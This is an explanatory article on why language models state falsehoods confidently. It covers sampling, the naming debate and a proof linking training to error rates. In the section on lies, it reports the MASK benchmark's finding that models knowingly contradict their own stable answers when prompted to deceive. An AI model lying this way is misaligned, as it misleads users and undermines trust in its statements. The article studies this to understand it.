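# How to describe and govern confident falsehoods produced by language models

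## What is a confident falsehood, and in what two ways can it be analysed?

A confident falsehood is a false statement that a large language model presents as fact, with no sign of doubt. Most technical papers call it a hallucination, though some people criticise the term. Large language models are computer programs that write by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text is likely to come next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Much of their output is true, but some is false, and the false parts are usually written in the same fluent, assured prose as the rest.

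OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a typical confident falsehood. The company's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of their number, and got three different titles, all wrong. We can analyse such an answer by asking how probabilities inside the model produced it, or by asking what people may lose if they believe it. Both analyses require some understanding of how a model writes.

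### How a language model writes

Software first cuts text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in that vocabulary. In Barolo's example, after the words "The study found that", "participants" might get 8%, "women" 6%, "men" 5% and "students" 3%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. In a procedure called sampling, the program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it picks a special token that marks the end.

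The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, in which the bar means "given":

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Each token a language model samples becomes part of the context for the next, so an unlucky early sample can lead the model to complete the sentence falsely.

A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one. The model produces a score z for each token, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/τ), where τ is the temperature. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives the example of "The dog chased", where the next token has a probability of 0.659 for "cat", 0.242 for "ball" and 0.099 for "car" when τ is 1. Halving τ squares these probabilities before rescaling them to add up to one, which raises "cat" to about 0.86. Doubling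 τ takes their square roots before rescaling, which lowers "cat" to about 0.50. With τ close to zero, the model gives its most likely continuation nearly every time. This makes its output more consistent but does not help when the most likely continuation is false. Some models, including GPT-5, no longer let users set the temperature. According to Barolo, a setting for how much reasoning the model should do has replaced it.

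The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens of existing text and adjusts its billions of parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. As OpenAI points out, the text has no labels showing which statements are true. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and may well treat a question as the start of a list of questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The developer first trains it on instructions paired with good responses, then uses people's rankings of alternative responses to make the kind they prefer more likely. Many current models also learn to write out intermediate reasoning before the answer. Post-training changes the probabilities, but the assistant still writes by sampling from them.

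Retrieval adds outside documents to a model's context. A model can't compute today's weather in Vienna from its parameters, but it can produce a structured request for a weather service. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the forecast to the context, and the model then continues generating text. Web search works the same way. This helps a great deal with facts the model never learned, but something must still determine when to search and how far to trust the results. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe this as solving a storage problem and taking on a control problem.

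### Where the definition draws its lines

A confident falsehood is a false statement worded without any sign that it might be wrong. A wrong answer that begins "I'm not certain, but it may be" therefore doesn't qualify. Yona and colleagues make the same distinction, and treat a properly hedged error as a hypothesis that the reader can check. Fiction doesn't qualify either, since a story does not present its events as fact.

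A confident falsehood differs from a lie because its definition does not mention intent. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) follows a standard philosophical account on which a liar states something he believes to be false and means the listener to accept it. It uses stable answers as a stand-in for belief. The test first gives the model a prompt that creates pressure to deceive, such as a request for a misleading press statement. It then puts a neutral question about the same fact three times, adds two indirect yes-or-no questions, and counts a belief only if the answers agree. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts that stable answer. Among ten prominent models of early 2025, the share of lies ran from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across a wider set, models trained with more computing power were more accurate and, if anything,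 less honest, so ignorance and deception evidently vary separately, whether or not "belief" is the right word for what the test measures. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) draws a similar distinction, and measures lying only where the prompt supplies a motive for a false answer and the model can give the true one.

A lie and an innocent falsehood may consist of the same words, so the only way to tell them apart is to ask the model again without the pressure to lie.

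Language models copy some falsehoods from their training text. If thousands of web pages carry a popular misconception, a model that predicts web pages well will reproduce it. Ren and colleagues recall that older models repeated misconceptions more often as they grew, until still larger ones reversed the trend. Because people made these mistakes first, one can in principle find the pages that contain them and remove them. By contrast, a chatbot can produce the false dissertation titles even if nobody has written them anywhere. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, accept that false training text causes some falsehoods, but prove that pretraining creates pressure towards others even when every training sentence is true.

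Researchers assess an output's factuality by comparing it with the world, and its faithfulness by comparing it with the document or instructions that the user supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of a summary claiming that the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article says the agency approved it in 2019. That summary is neither factual nor faithful. An output can also fail only one of these tests. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) describes an answer about the author of *Pride and Prejudice* that adds a completion date for the manuscript, 1797, which may well be right but is not in the reference text. Conversely, a faithful summary of a mistaken article repeats the mistake, so only a comparison with the world can establish whether a statement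 is a confident falsehood.

### Sounding sure and being sure

A language model's firm tone is only weak evidence that it has the facts right, though it is natural to read more into it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the work on accuracy and hallucination, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if the model knew it. It replied 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three answers were wrong, and each was a bare date with no expression of doubt.

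Yona and colleagues distinguish linguistic uncertainty, the doubt that an answer's wording expresses, from intrinsic uncertainty, the chance that another run would produce an answer with a conflicting meaning ("3 July" and "the third of July" agree). In the birthday case, intrinsic uncertainty was high, but the wording expressed no doubt. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) report in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* that this mismatch is common. Models give conflicting answers when a query is repeated, and those answers typically contain either no hedge or one that does not reflect how much the answers vary.

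The gap is less odd given that the tone is sampled text too. In ordinary writing, "was born on" is followed by a date, and hardly ever by an admission that the writer has forgotten it. Yona and colleagues note that base models rarely express doubt unprompted, having learned from authoritative prose, and cite growing evidence that post-training makes assistants more overconfident than their base models. The reader also sees only one of the answers the model could have sampled. Even good calibration, meaning that claims given a probability of 70% are true about 70% of the time, would not help this reader by itself. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) observe in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* that calibration is a property of the model's internal probabilities and is not automatically conveyed to the user.

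In other confident falsehoods, the model's distribution is instead concentrated on one wrong answer, which every run gives. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes". The wording matches the probability, so candour about uncertainty would not expose the error. Asking the question several times would not expose it either, because, as Müller and colleagues point out, checking for inconsistency cannot detect when a model is consistently wrong.

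### The statement as a draw

On 11 November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude gave "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", supposedly traded on the New York Stock Exchange, although the name doesn't match the initials. DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". One real meaning is the Production Guild of Great Britain.

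The first way of analysing such an answer, which one may call distributional, asks what made it probable. Kalai and colleagues model a pretrained system as a probability distribution p̂ over plausible texts and divide those texts into a valid set V and an error set E. The error rate is the total probability that falls on E:

err = Σ p̂(x), summed over all x in E

A plausible answer to the PGGB question is a few words with the right initials that together resemble a name, and a great many phrases fit. If the training text seldom spelled the acronym out, little in the model favours the true expansion, and the probability is spread across the alternatives. Once the model has sampled "Polynomial", a mathematical word beginning with G becomes likely, and "Gaussian" then makes "Gradient" even more likely. Each word is reasonable given the one before. "I don't know" belongs to V, but the model produces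 it only if training has given it enough probability.

Now suppose a building manager asks an assistant for the load limit of a particular elevator, and hardly any text online states it. The form of the answer is again easy to predict, a round number followed by "kg", but the model could not have learned any pattern that gives the value. It spreads probability over 630, 800, 1,000 and a few other numbers, and replies "The maximum load is 1,000 kg", although the plate in the elevator reads 800.

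The mechanism and the error rate may be the same in both cases. The distributional analysis helps identify dangerous questions, which are those about details that few texts record. It also suggests remedies, such as putting the elevator's manual into the context or moving probability towards an admission of ignorance. But the sum over E counts a wrong acronym and a wrong load limit equally if they are equally probable.

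### The statement as a risk

The second analysis treats the answer as an event that may hurt someone. It needs a likelihood, a person exposed and a loss. For a question c, one can write the expected harm as

risk = Σ p(r | c) × P(someone acts on r) × loss(r), summed over the false answers r

The distributional analysis supplies only the first factor. In the acronym example, a curious reader looks up a Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth, finds nothing and loses a few minutes. In the elevator example, the manager may put the wrong limit on a sign, exposing passengers who never saw the conversation. Kalai and colleagues also note that invented acronyms do less harm than invented capacity limits. The direction of the error matters too. An answer of 630 kg would waste some trips, while 1,000 kg could lead to an overload, yet both belong to E.

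Whether a falsehood about an acronym or a load limit is harmful depends on the person who receives it. A false load limit does not harm an engineer who always reads the plate before loading, but someone with savings to invest could lose money over a fund that does not exist. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) accounts for this by scoring the likelihood of harm to the particular user separately from its severity. For example, advice to take on a large debt gets the highest likelihood score when the person asking has no income.

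Users seem to make a similar distinction on their own. Participants in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) regarded hallucinations as a routine nuisance and harmful output as a separate category. One had received advice to sterilise laboratory frogs with ethanol, which would have killed the frogs, and a better prompt afterwards could not have reversed that.

Risk can rise even as the error rate falls. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) raises this possibility for the most advanced models, because readers may be more inclined to act on their answers. In a hypothetical example, an older model errs in 10 of every 100 answers and readers act on a tenth of those errors, so one falsehood per 100 answers causes harm. If its successor errs in only 4 but readers act on half of them, two falsehoods per 100 answers cause harm.

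### What each analysis leaves out

The distributional analysis does not account for the reader. Müller and colleagues criticise the standard taxonomies of hallucination for the same omission, since they classify a text by its relation to some reference. A hedged error that a user notices and discounts can get the same label as a confident error that the user acts on.

The risk analysis does not explain what causes falsehoods. A hospital that ranked every dangerous answer by its likely harm would learn where to station a human checker, but not why the answers occurred or whether the next version of the model will produce fewer. Some forms of the analysis do not even establish that a statement is false. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes testing medical chatbots for language that could plausibly lead to harm if a patient acted on it, such as directions about treatment, and deliberately does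 not assess correctness. An instruction to stop taking a drug counts as such language whether it is sound or disastrous.

Its inputs are also hard to obtain. The developer, the organisation that trains the model, can estimate p(r | c) by running the same question many times. The other two factors depend on who is asking and what they are about to do, and Kalai and colleagues concede that assessing different harms is challenging. The deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use, is often better placed to know, for example, that a question about a load limit comes from someone about to print a sign.

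## Should it be called hallucination, confabulation or bullshit?

People who study confident falsehoods disagree about what to call them. The choice matters because each common name implies a rough account of how the falsehood arises, and usually suggests who should be held responsible for it. The usual name, "hallucination", was originally a favourable term in computer science.

### From enlarged faces to false statements

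*Hallucinating Faces* (Baker and Kanade, 2000) described a program for enlarging the tiny faces that surveillance cameras record. From images of 12 by 16 pixels, it could produce one of 96 by 128, with 64 times as many pixels. For each point in the new picture, the program searched a collection of high-resolution faces for the one whose coarse features at that point best matched the input's, and copied its fine detail. It then computed the picture that best fit both the copied detail and the original pixels. In a test on 100 faces, the program beat ordinary interpolation almost every time once the collection was large enough. It did worse than interpolation on a mixed set of mostly outdoor scenes because it had learned only from faces.

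The extra pixels were "in effect, hallucinated", and producing them was the method's achievement. Baker and Kanade (1999) had already used the word in a technical report of the same title. In *Limits on Super-Resolution and How to Break Them* (2002), they named this kind of method a "hallucination algorithm".

The hazard was there from the start. Baker and Kanade point out that enlarging a picture adds no new information, yet they expect a person trying to recognise the face to be "much more confident" when looking at the larger version. They count this as a benefit. The invented load limit for an elevator is a similar plausible detail, but the face program had to produce a picture that agreed with the small original, whereas nothing requires the language model's number to match the elevator's real limit.

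The word "hallucination" later became a criticism, notably in research on automatic summaries. *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) notes that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 described hallucination as producing content that is "nonsensical or untruthful in relation to certain sources", citing a 2020 paper on summarisation by Maynez and colleagues. That definition concerns faithfulness to sources. By September 2025, however, OpenAI was applying the word to plausible but incorrect statements in general.

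The word still has a narrower sense in medicine. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) reserves it for plausible errors and excludes obvious ones that engineers can trace to a known fault of the device. Whether an error counts therefore depends on the user, since a radiologist may spot an error in an image that fools a layperson. On this account, a system that makes fewer harmful errors could still leave patients worse off, because the usual safeguards may miss plausible errors.

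### The clinical objection

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, such as hearing a voice in an empty room. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that a language model has no sensory experiences to mistake for reality. In their view, it makes things up. Pantsar and Fabry cite Østergaard and Nielbo's complaint that the metaphor is stigmatising as well as imprecise. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) sets this dispute aside and applies the word to users who come to hallucinate with a chatbot's help.

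Borrowing a clinical term has had some use. Müller and colleagues observe that psychiatrists devised scales to measure the intensity, frequency and impact of a private experience, and cite this as a precedent for their own questionnaire, but they deny any likeness between patient and machine.

Patients aren't blamed for hallucinating, so applying the word to a product suggests that the machine is afflicted and leaves out the company that built it. An article from the United Nations University objects that this excuses developers by presenting a predictable failure of a technical design as a charming human quirk. Pantsar and Fabry suspect that this suits the companies. They note that OpenAI kept using the term after conceding, in a footnote to the GPT-4 report, that it may suggest a human-like system and give people a wrong idea of how the model learns. This is thin evidence of a motive, because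 researchers outside the company were using the word too.

### The case for confabulation

Smith and colleagues prefer "confabulation", producing false details without recognising that they are false. People with dementia or a brain injury may do this, reconstructing an answer from what they know, what they expect and the context. The comparison fits the invented birthdays in the previous section rather well, as nothing about them suggests an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues concede that the word is less well known and less evocative.

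They also extend the analogy to anatomy. Confabulation often accompanies damage to the right side of the brain. On the account they follow, the left side then dominates and works in a literal and overly optimistic way. They liken a language model to that left hemisphere and a human overseer to the missing right one. The comparison, though memorable, is not evidence that oversight works and doesn't help anyone predict which answers will be false.

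Patients are not to blame for confabulating, just as they are not to blame for hallucinating. Responsibility passes to whoever knows of the condition and still relies on the patient's account. Smith and colleagues assign that role to the human overseer.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted the clinical term "confabulation" in its 2024 guidance on the risks of generative AI. NIST applies the term to confidently stated but false content that may mislead users, and its definition leaves out the clinical theory about memory.

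### Bullshit, soft and hard

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made "bullshit" a technical term. On his account, a liar pays attention to the truth because he wants to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. A student trying to sound as if he has done the reading may say several true things, but he doesn't say them because they are true.

In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argued that "bullshit", in Frankfurt's sense, describes ChatGPT better than "hallucination" or "confabulation" does. They distinguish soft bullshit, which is speech produced with indifference to truth but no intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, from hard bullshit, which includes that intention.

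"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth, and so produces bullshit in the soft sense, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, they reflect what its makers built it to do, which was to produce text that reads like a person's, and false sentences can serve that purpose as well as true ones.

The argument for hard bullshit is more tentative. Training resembles artificial selection, and some philosophers hold that selection can give a thing a purpose, as a heart has the purpose of pumping blood. ChatGPT's purpose would then be to pass for a speaker with beliefs and intentions, which misleads people about what it is doing. Hicks and colleagues grant that this depends on controversial views about minds. They also argue that even if the program intends nothing, its creators and users do, and someone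 who passes off its text without caring whether it is true is a bullshitter in the ordinary sense.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" concludes that even true outputs are bullshit, because the process that produces them is indifferent to truth. "Hallucination" and "confabulation" both suggest that something has gone wrong, yet the model predicts the next token in the same way whether the sentence turns out true or false. A reader who accepts this argument should be wary of every answer.

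Hicks and colleagues consider the objection that a rock doesn't care about truth either, and reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces what look like assertions. But a railway departure board also produces what look like assertions without caring about truth, and nobody calls its output bullshit, because engineers connected it to information about the trains. Whether text is bullshit therefore depends on whether the process that produces it makes it depend on the facts, not on whether that process cares about truth. For a language model, one has to find that out by experiment.

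The evidence that language models are indifferent to truth is mixed. Pantsar and Fabry list factual accuracy among the aims of ChatGPT's later training, so its makers were not only trying to make it sound human. True and false answers also don't always arise in quite the same way, because although sampling works identically for both, a model's answers usually vary far more for an obscure birthday than for a well-documented fact. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a mechanism in one of the company's Claude models that makes it decline questions by default, and that is switched off by signals that a name is familiar. A process wholly indifferent to truth would have no such mechanism. But if a model carries a signal of ignorance and still produces a confident date, "bullshit" in Frankfurt's sense fits it better, since a bluffing student also has some idea that he hasn't done the reading. Indifference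 to truth seems to be a matter of degree and may vary between models and questions, so a label meant for every output fits poorly.

Hicks and colleagues also object to "hallucination" on practical grounds. They argue that engineers who believe a model misperceives the world will try to fix it by connecting it to real sources, and that such attempts had disappointed by 2024. This objection has held up less well than their others, because retrieval now helps considerably.

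Of the three metaphors, only "bullshit" expresses blame, but it doesn't specify who is to blame. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an opinion article in Scientific American, warns that attributing agency to a program may shift blame away from its users and programmers, and recommends the term "bullshit machine" to counter this. Yet a bullshitter is ordinarily a person with a bad attitude, so "bullshit" could just as easily make readers annoyed at the software.

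### Doing without metaphors

Pantsar and Fabry reject all three words. They start from the theory of the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson that a metaphor helps people understand an unfamiliar subject by mapping features of a familiar one onto it. A metaphor can fail because the two subjects are too different, because no workable mapping exists, or because the supposedly familiar subject is itself unclear.

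On their account, "hallucination" fails in all these ways. Scholars disagree about what hallucinations are, but all agree that they are conscious experiences, and there is no evidence that a chatbot has such experiences. Hallucinations are also a kind of perception, whereas writing an answer is language production, which psychologists class as a kind of action. The meaning of "confabulation" is equally unsettled, and the term covers symptoms of dementia as well as the everyday behaviour of young children. One could restrict it to false memories, but these concern a person's own past, and a chatbot has no such past to misremember.

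Critics of the term "bullshit" say that a chatbot has no agenda and isn't engaged in an activity the way a speaker is. They add that the argument for the hard sense conflates having intentions with behaving in ways that let people ascribe them, and the chatbot's intentions with those of its developers.

The complaint about hard bullshit seems right. The one about soft bullshit is weaker, because that definition requires only the absence of an intention, and a system without any agenda trivially meets that condition. The demand for a clear source is probably also too strict, because "computer virus" misleads hardly anyone even though biologists still argue about whether viruses are alive.

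Pantsar and Fabry would call the outputs "factually incorrect", "inaccurate" or simply "wrong". They anticipate the objection that this is only a matter of words, and answer that some people will take the words literally. Most people understand that a thermostat has no desires, but this is less obvious with a chatbot, and someone who believes that a chatbot understands may turn to it for emotional advice it isn't qualified to give.

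Plain words such as "wrong" don't imply a theory of the mechanism. But "wrong" covers an outdated price and an arithmetic slip as well as an invented dissertation, and it doesn't indicate the assured wording that makes some errors hard to notice. "Confident falsehood" does indicate that wording. It implies neither a mechanism nor blame, so anyone who uses it has to argue for both separately.

### Names that start from people

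Other proposed terms focus on people rather than the machine. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) discusses one of them, "AI mirage". A mirage is a real optical effect that an observer misreads, so the term attributes the mistake to the reader and implies that the reader is partly responsible for it.

The term "careless speech" shifts attention to the provider. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of the University of Oxford introduced it in 2024 for responses that are plausible, helpful and confident but contain factual inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. They define it as a type of harm. A single instance may be too subtle to injure anyone, but many instances over years could degrade what people know and damage science, education and a democratic society's shared stock of facts.

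"Careless speech", the term used by Wachter and colleagues, does not explain how a falsehood arises. A falsehood copied from a bad web page and one produced by sampling alone are equally careless if the provider did too little to prevent them. The term is the most definite of the names about blame, because only people and organisations can take care or fail to. Wachter and colleagues go on to consider a legal duty for providers to build models that tell the truth.

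The term is broader than "confident falsehood", since a response can be biased or one-sided without containing a false sentence. It also describes a different kind of loss from that caused by a wrong load limit on a sign, where one answer endangers identifiable passengers. Finally, the term implies that the developer was careless, which a court would want proved for the particular answer.

### Does the name change what readers think?

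Most of these arguments assume that the name for these falsehoods affects how much people trust a system or whom they hold responsible. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly by giving readers the same falsehood under different names, though several have varied related factors.

To study trust, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) asked 954 people in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* to choose between pairs of fictional products, one described in human-like terms and the other not. Overall, the human-like wording did not make people more likely to trust a product, but it may have mattered for particular products. In one of the studies, 71 of the 111 people who said they would trust a recommender called IntelliTrade over the other product had read its human-like description. These results concern products that participants only imagined using.

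A much stronger intervention than a change of name did change beliefs. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people who watched a video presenting language models as companions attributed more developed thinking and feeling to them than other participants did. Videos presenting them as machines or tools changed attitudes to the models but not beliefs about their mental capacities. Freire and colleagues argue that fluent language already gives an impression of a mind behind it, which they call linguistic pareidolia, after the habit of seeing faces in clouds. They think this impression can persist even when people know they are dealing with a computer. If so, it would be hard to dispel by changing a name.

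Telling people that an answer is false has a clearer effect. Liu, Jiang and Pang (2026), in *GAI hallucinations and user dependence*, showed 546 people the same dialogue, labelled either as containing fabricated information or as verified by someone. Those who saw the fabrication label reported lower trust. But because the two labels differed on whether the information was accurate, the result can't show whether calling an answer "hallucinated" affects trust differently from calling it "wrong".

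*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* found that people ascribed more responsibility to an AI system when a story described it as an artist than when the story described it as an artist's tool. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) tested a case closer to a confident falsehood. They had 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a fictional language model whose home cure for a cold put several people in hospital and killed one. One version presented the model as an agent, and the other as the company's instrument. On a scale of 1 to 100, students rated the AI's responsibility at an average of 49.9 in the agent version and 49.1 in the instrument version, and the company's at 72.1 and 69.3.

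Petersen and Almor found effects only in statistical models that accounted for the students' experience with AI. Students with little experience held the AI more responsible when the text made it the agent. The agent wording also appeared to reduce the company's responsibility, although the raw averages differ slightly in the opposite direction. This second effect was stronger among experienced students, even though the researchers had expected the wording to influence them less. The two versions also differ in content, since only the agent version describes the recommendation as an error and only the instrument version mentions the company's data. A direct test could keep the story the same and vary only whether it says that Dr. A.I. hallucinated, confabulated, bullshitted or got it wrong.

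## Why does a model trained on true text produce falsehoods?

Training on true text does not by itself make falsehoods inevitable. A program that recites random sentences from an error-free book never states a falsehood, and neither does one that answers every question with "I don't know". But both are poor models of how people write, since the first can produce nothing outside the book and the second only one sentence. In a proof that Nature published in April 2026, Kalai and colleagues show that a model that does fit its training text will err wherever it cannot distinguish valid statements from erroneous ones. They compare writing with the easier task of judging a finished statement.

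### From writing to judging

For sentences that give people's birthdays, V is again the set of valid sentences, including "I don't know", and E is the set of errors. The training text comes from a distribution p that gives E zero probability, and p̂ is the trained model's distribution.

In the judging task, "Is it valid?", a fair coin determines the source of each text. On heads, the text is drawn from p, so it is valid. On tails, it is drawn uniformly at random from E. The judge sees only the text and has to call it valid or erroneous, and blind guessing is wrong half the time.

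Language models aren't trained to play this game, but we can use a model's probabilities to play it by calling a text x valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E, and erroneous otherwise. If a model wrote the full range of valid texts and nothing else, this method would be almost perfectly accurate, since every error would have probability zero and most valid texts would be above the threshold. So if the method is inaccurate with a well-fitted model, that model must assign some probability to errors.

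### The bound and its proof

Let A be the set of texts that this strategy accepts as valid, and err_iiv the share of rounds it gets wrong. The result is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between p̂(A), the share of the model's output that falls in A, and p(A), the share of the training distribution that does. An auditor can estimate δ by sampling generated texts and training texts and comparing the share of each that falls above the threshold.

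A player can go wrong by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid text, and each kind of text comes up in half the rounds. So 2 × err_iiv equals the share of E that the player accepts plus the share of p that the player rejects.

Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E| under p̂. If there are k accepted errors, the model writes one of them with a probability of at least k/|E|, which is the share of E that the strategy accepts. The first part is therefore no larger than the probability that the model writes an accepted error.

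The second part, the share of p that the strategy rejects, is within δ of the share of p̂ that it rejects. The rejected share of p̂ consists of valid texts and errors. Each rejected valid text has a probability of at most 1/|E| under p̂, so together they have at most |V|/|E|. The second part is therefore at most the probability that the model produces a rejected error, plus |V|/|E|, plus δ.

Accepted and rejected errors together make up all of the model's errors, so adding the two parts shows that 2 × err_iiv is at most err + |V|/|E| + δ. Rearranging gives the bound.

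The bound holds for any system fitted to a distribution of text, whether or not it writes one token at a time. OpenAI's 2025 preprint of the work therefore rejects the idea that the basic cause of hallucinations is a model starting sentences it cannot truthfully finish, such as "Adam Kalai was born on".

When the model answers questions, the ratio |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid responses to any question divided by the smallest number of erroneous ones. For a birthday in a fixed format there are two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates. Suppose the strategy misjudges 15% of rounds and miscalibration is 0.02. Then

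err ≥ 2 × 0.15 − 2/364 − 0.02 ≈ 0.27

and the model answers falsely at least about 27% of the time.

The bound can be nearly exact. Suppose the model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the strategy rejects every date, including the true one, and loses half the rounds. With no miscalibration, the bound gives an error rate of at least 99.5%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

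### Why training keeps miscalibration small

When δ, the model's miscalibration, is large, the bound allows a low error rate but does not guarantee one. Suppose people in the training text always answer the birthday question with a date. A model that always replies "I don't know" then has a δ of 1 and an error rate of zero. A model that always replies "3 July" about someone born in October also has a δ of 1, but it is always wrong.

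Pretraining discourages both kinds of miscalibration. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over texts drawn from p, so giving real text a low probability raises the loss sharply. The two error-free programs described at the start have infinite loss, because each gives zero probability to the true sentences it cannot produce, and −log 0 is infinite.

For models that come closer, we can multiply the probability of every text in A by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so they add up to one. At s = 1, where nothing changes, the slope of the loss with respect to s is p̂(A) − p(A), whose size is δ. If 70% of a model's output falls in A but only 60% of the training distribution does, lowering s slightly below 1 will reduce the loss. Training makes many small adjustments that reduce the loss, so it should already have made one this simple, provided the model's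 parameters can represent it.

This argument is about where training tends to settle, so it may not hold for a particular model. Good calibration also doesn't require much knowledge, since a model that gave every plausible text the same probability would have a δ of zero. But the measurements that OpenAI reproduces for GPT-4 fit the argument. The pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning.

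### Facts that appear only once

The lower limit on errors then depends mostly on how often the strategy misjudges. One reason it misjudges is that no pattern connects the question with the answer. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, call such facts arbitrary. Their example is the publication year of *The Shining*, which one can only learn by reading it somewhere. They call facts that follow from a rule systematic, such as the fact that 2.345754 is less than 8.754.

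Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already proved a bound for arbitrary facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), but only for a model producing statements unprompted. The Nature proof recovers that result and adds questions and the option to answer "I don't know".

The argument relies on an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose ten training sentences give birthdays. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give a different obscure person's. To estimate the probability that an eleventh sentence will be about somebody new, we count how many of the ten would have been about somebody new if the other nine had come first. Only the two about obscure people would have been, so the estimate is 2/10. This share is called the singleton rate, and the probability it estimates is called the missing mass.

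Algebra gives the same answer. If a fact has probability q, the expected singleton rate in N draws is the sum of q(1 − q)ᴺ⁻¹ over all facts, and the expected missing mass is the sum of q(1 − q)ᴺ. The two differ by at most 1/N.

The next step, which Kalai and colleagues call the key trick, concerns people who never appear in the training text. Nothing in training depended on such a person's birthday, so one may imagine drawing the date at random after training has finished. Suppose the model's strategy accepts k of the 365 possible dates. It rejects the true date with probability (365 − k)/365, and it accepts a randomly chosen wrong date with probability k/365. These add up to one whatever k is, so the strategy can expect to lose half the rounds about that person. Doubling a half gives one, and 2 × err_iiv is therefore at least about as large as the missing mass. Putting the singleton rate,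 sr, in its place gives, for birthdays,

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

which holds with a probability of at least 99%.

If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text appear only once, a base model should be expected to answer falsely on at least about 20% of birthday questions. Correction terms lower this floor, especially for small training sets. Assuming no miscalibration, the guaranteed floor is 18% with 100 million training examples but under 8% with one million. The calculation also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as they appear in the training text. Users who ask more often about obscure people should expect more errors.

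A calibrated model doesn't have to do much worse than this. Kalai and colleagues describe one that memorises every answer in the training text. On unseen questions, it abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks a date at random. With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million examples, it errs on no more than about 20% of questions.

The memorising model's errors concern people who are missing from the text, not the singletons, which it recalls perfectly. Singletons matter because their number indicates how much is missing. Real models are likely to do worse, because they also store facts poorly after a single exposure.

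### Capitals, letter counts and invented references

There are only about two hundred national capitals, and ordinary text mentions each many times. Their singleton rate is practically zero, so the theorem gives no reason to expect errors, and a model that memorises well will get them right. The same goes for Einstein's birthday, which large models seldom get wrong.

Invented references are harder to explain. Kalai and Vempala open with them as an example of the problem, but a published article's title usually appears several times, in the article itself, in catalogues and in other people's reference lists. Except for works that hardly anyone cites, the singleton rate is therefore low and does little to explain why a model would invent a title. A model that pairs a real author with a plausible title and the wrong journal has presumably failed to store or combine what was in its training text.

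The general bound covers this too, since it doesn't matter why the strategy misjudges. If even the best setting of a model's parameters leaves a misclassification rate of opt, one can put opt in place of err_iiv. For multiple-choice questions with C options, one right answer and no way to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove a cleaner version:

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a trigram model, the standard kind in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the previous two. The model has to finish "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". To choose between "her" and "his", it can use only the words "out of", which are the same in both sentences. It is therefore wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

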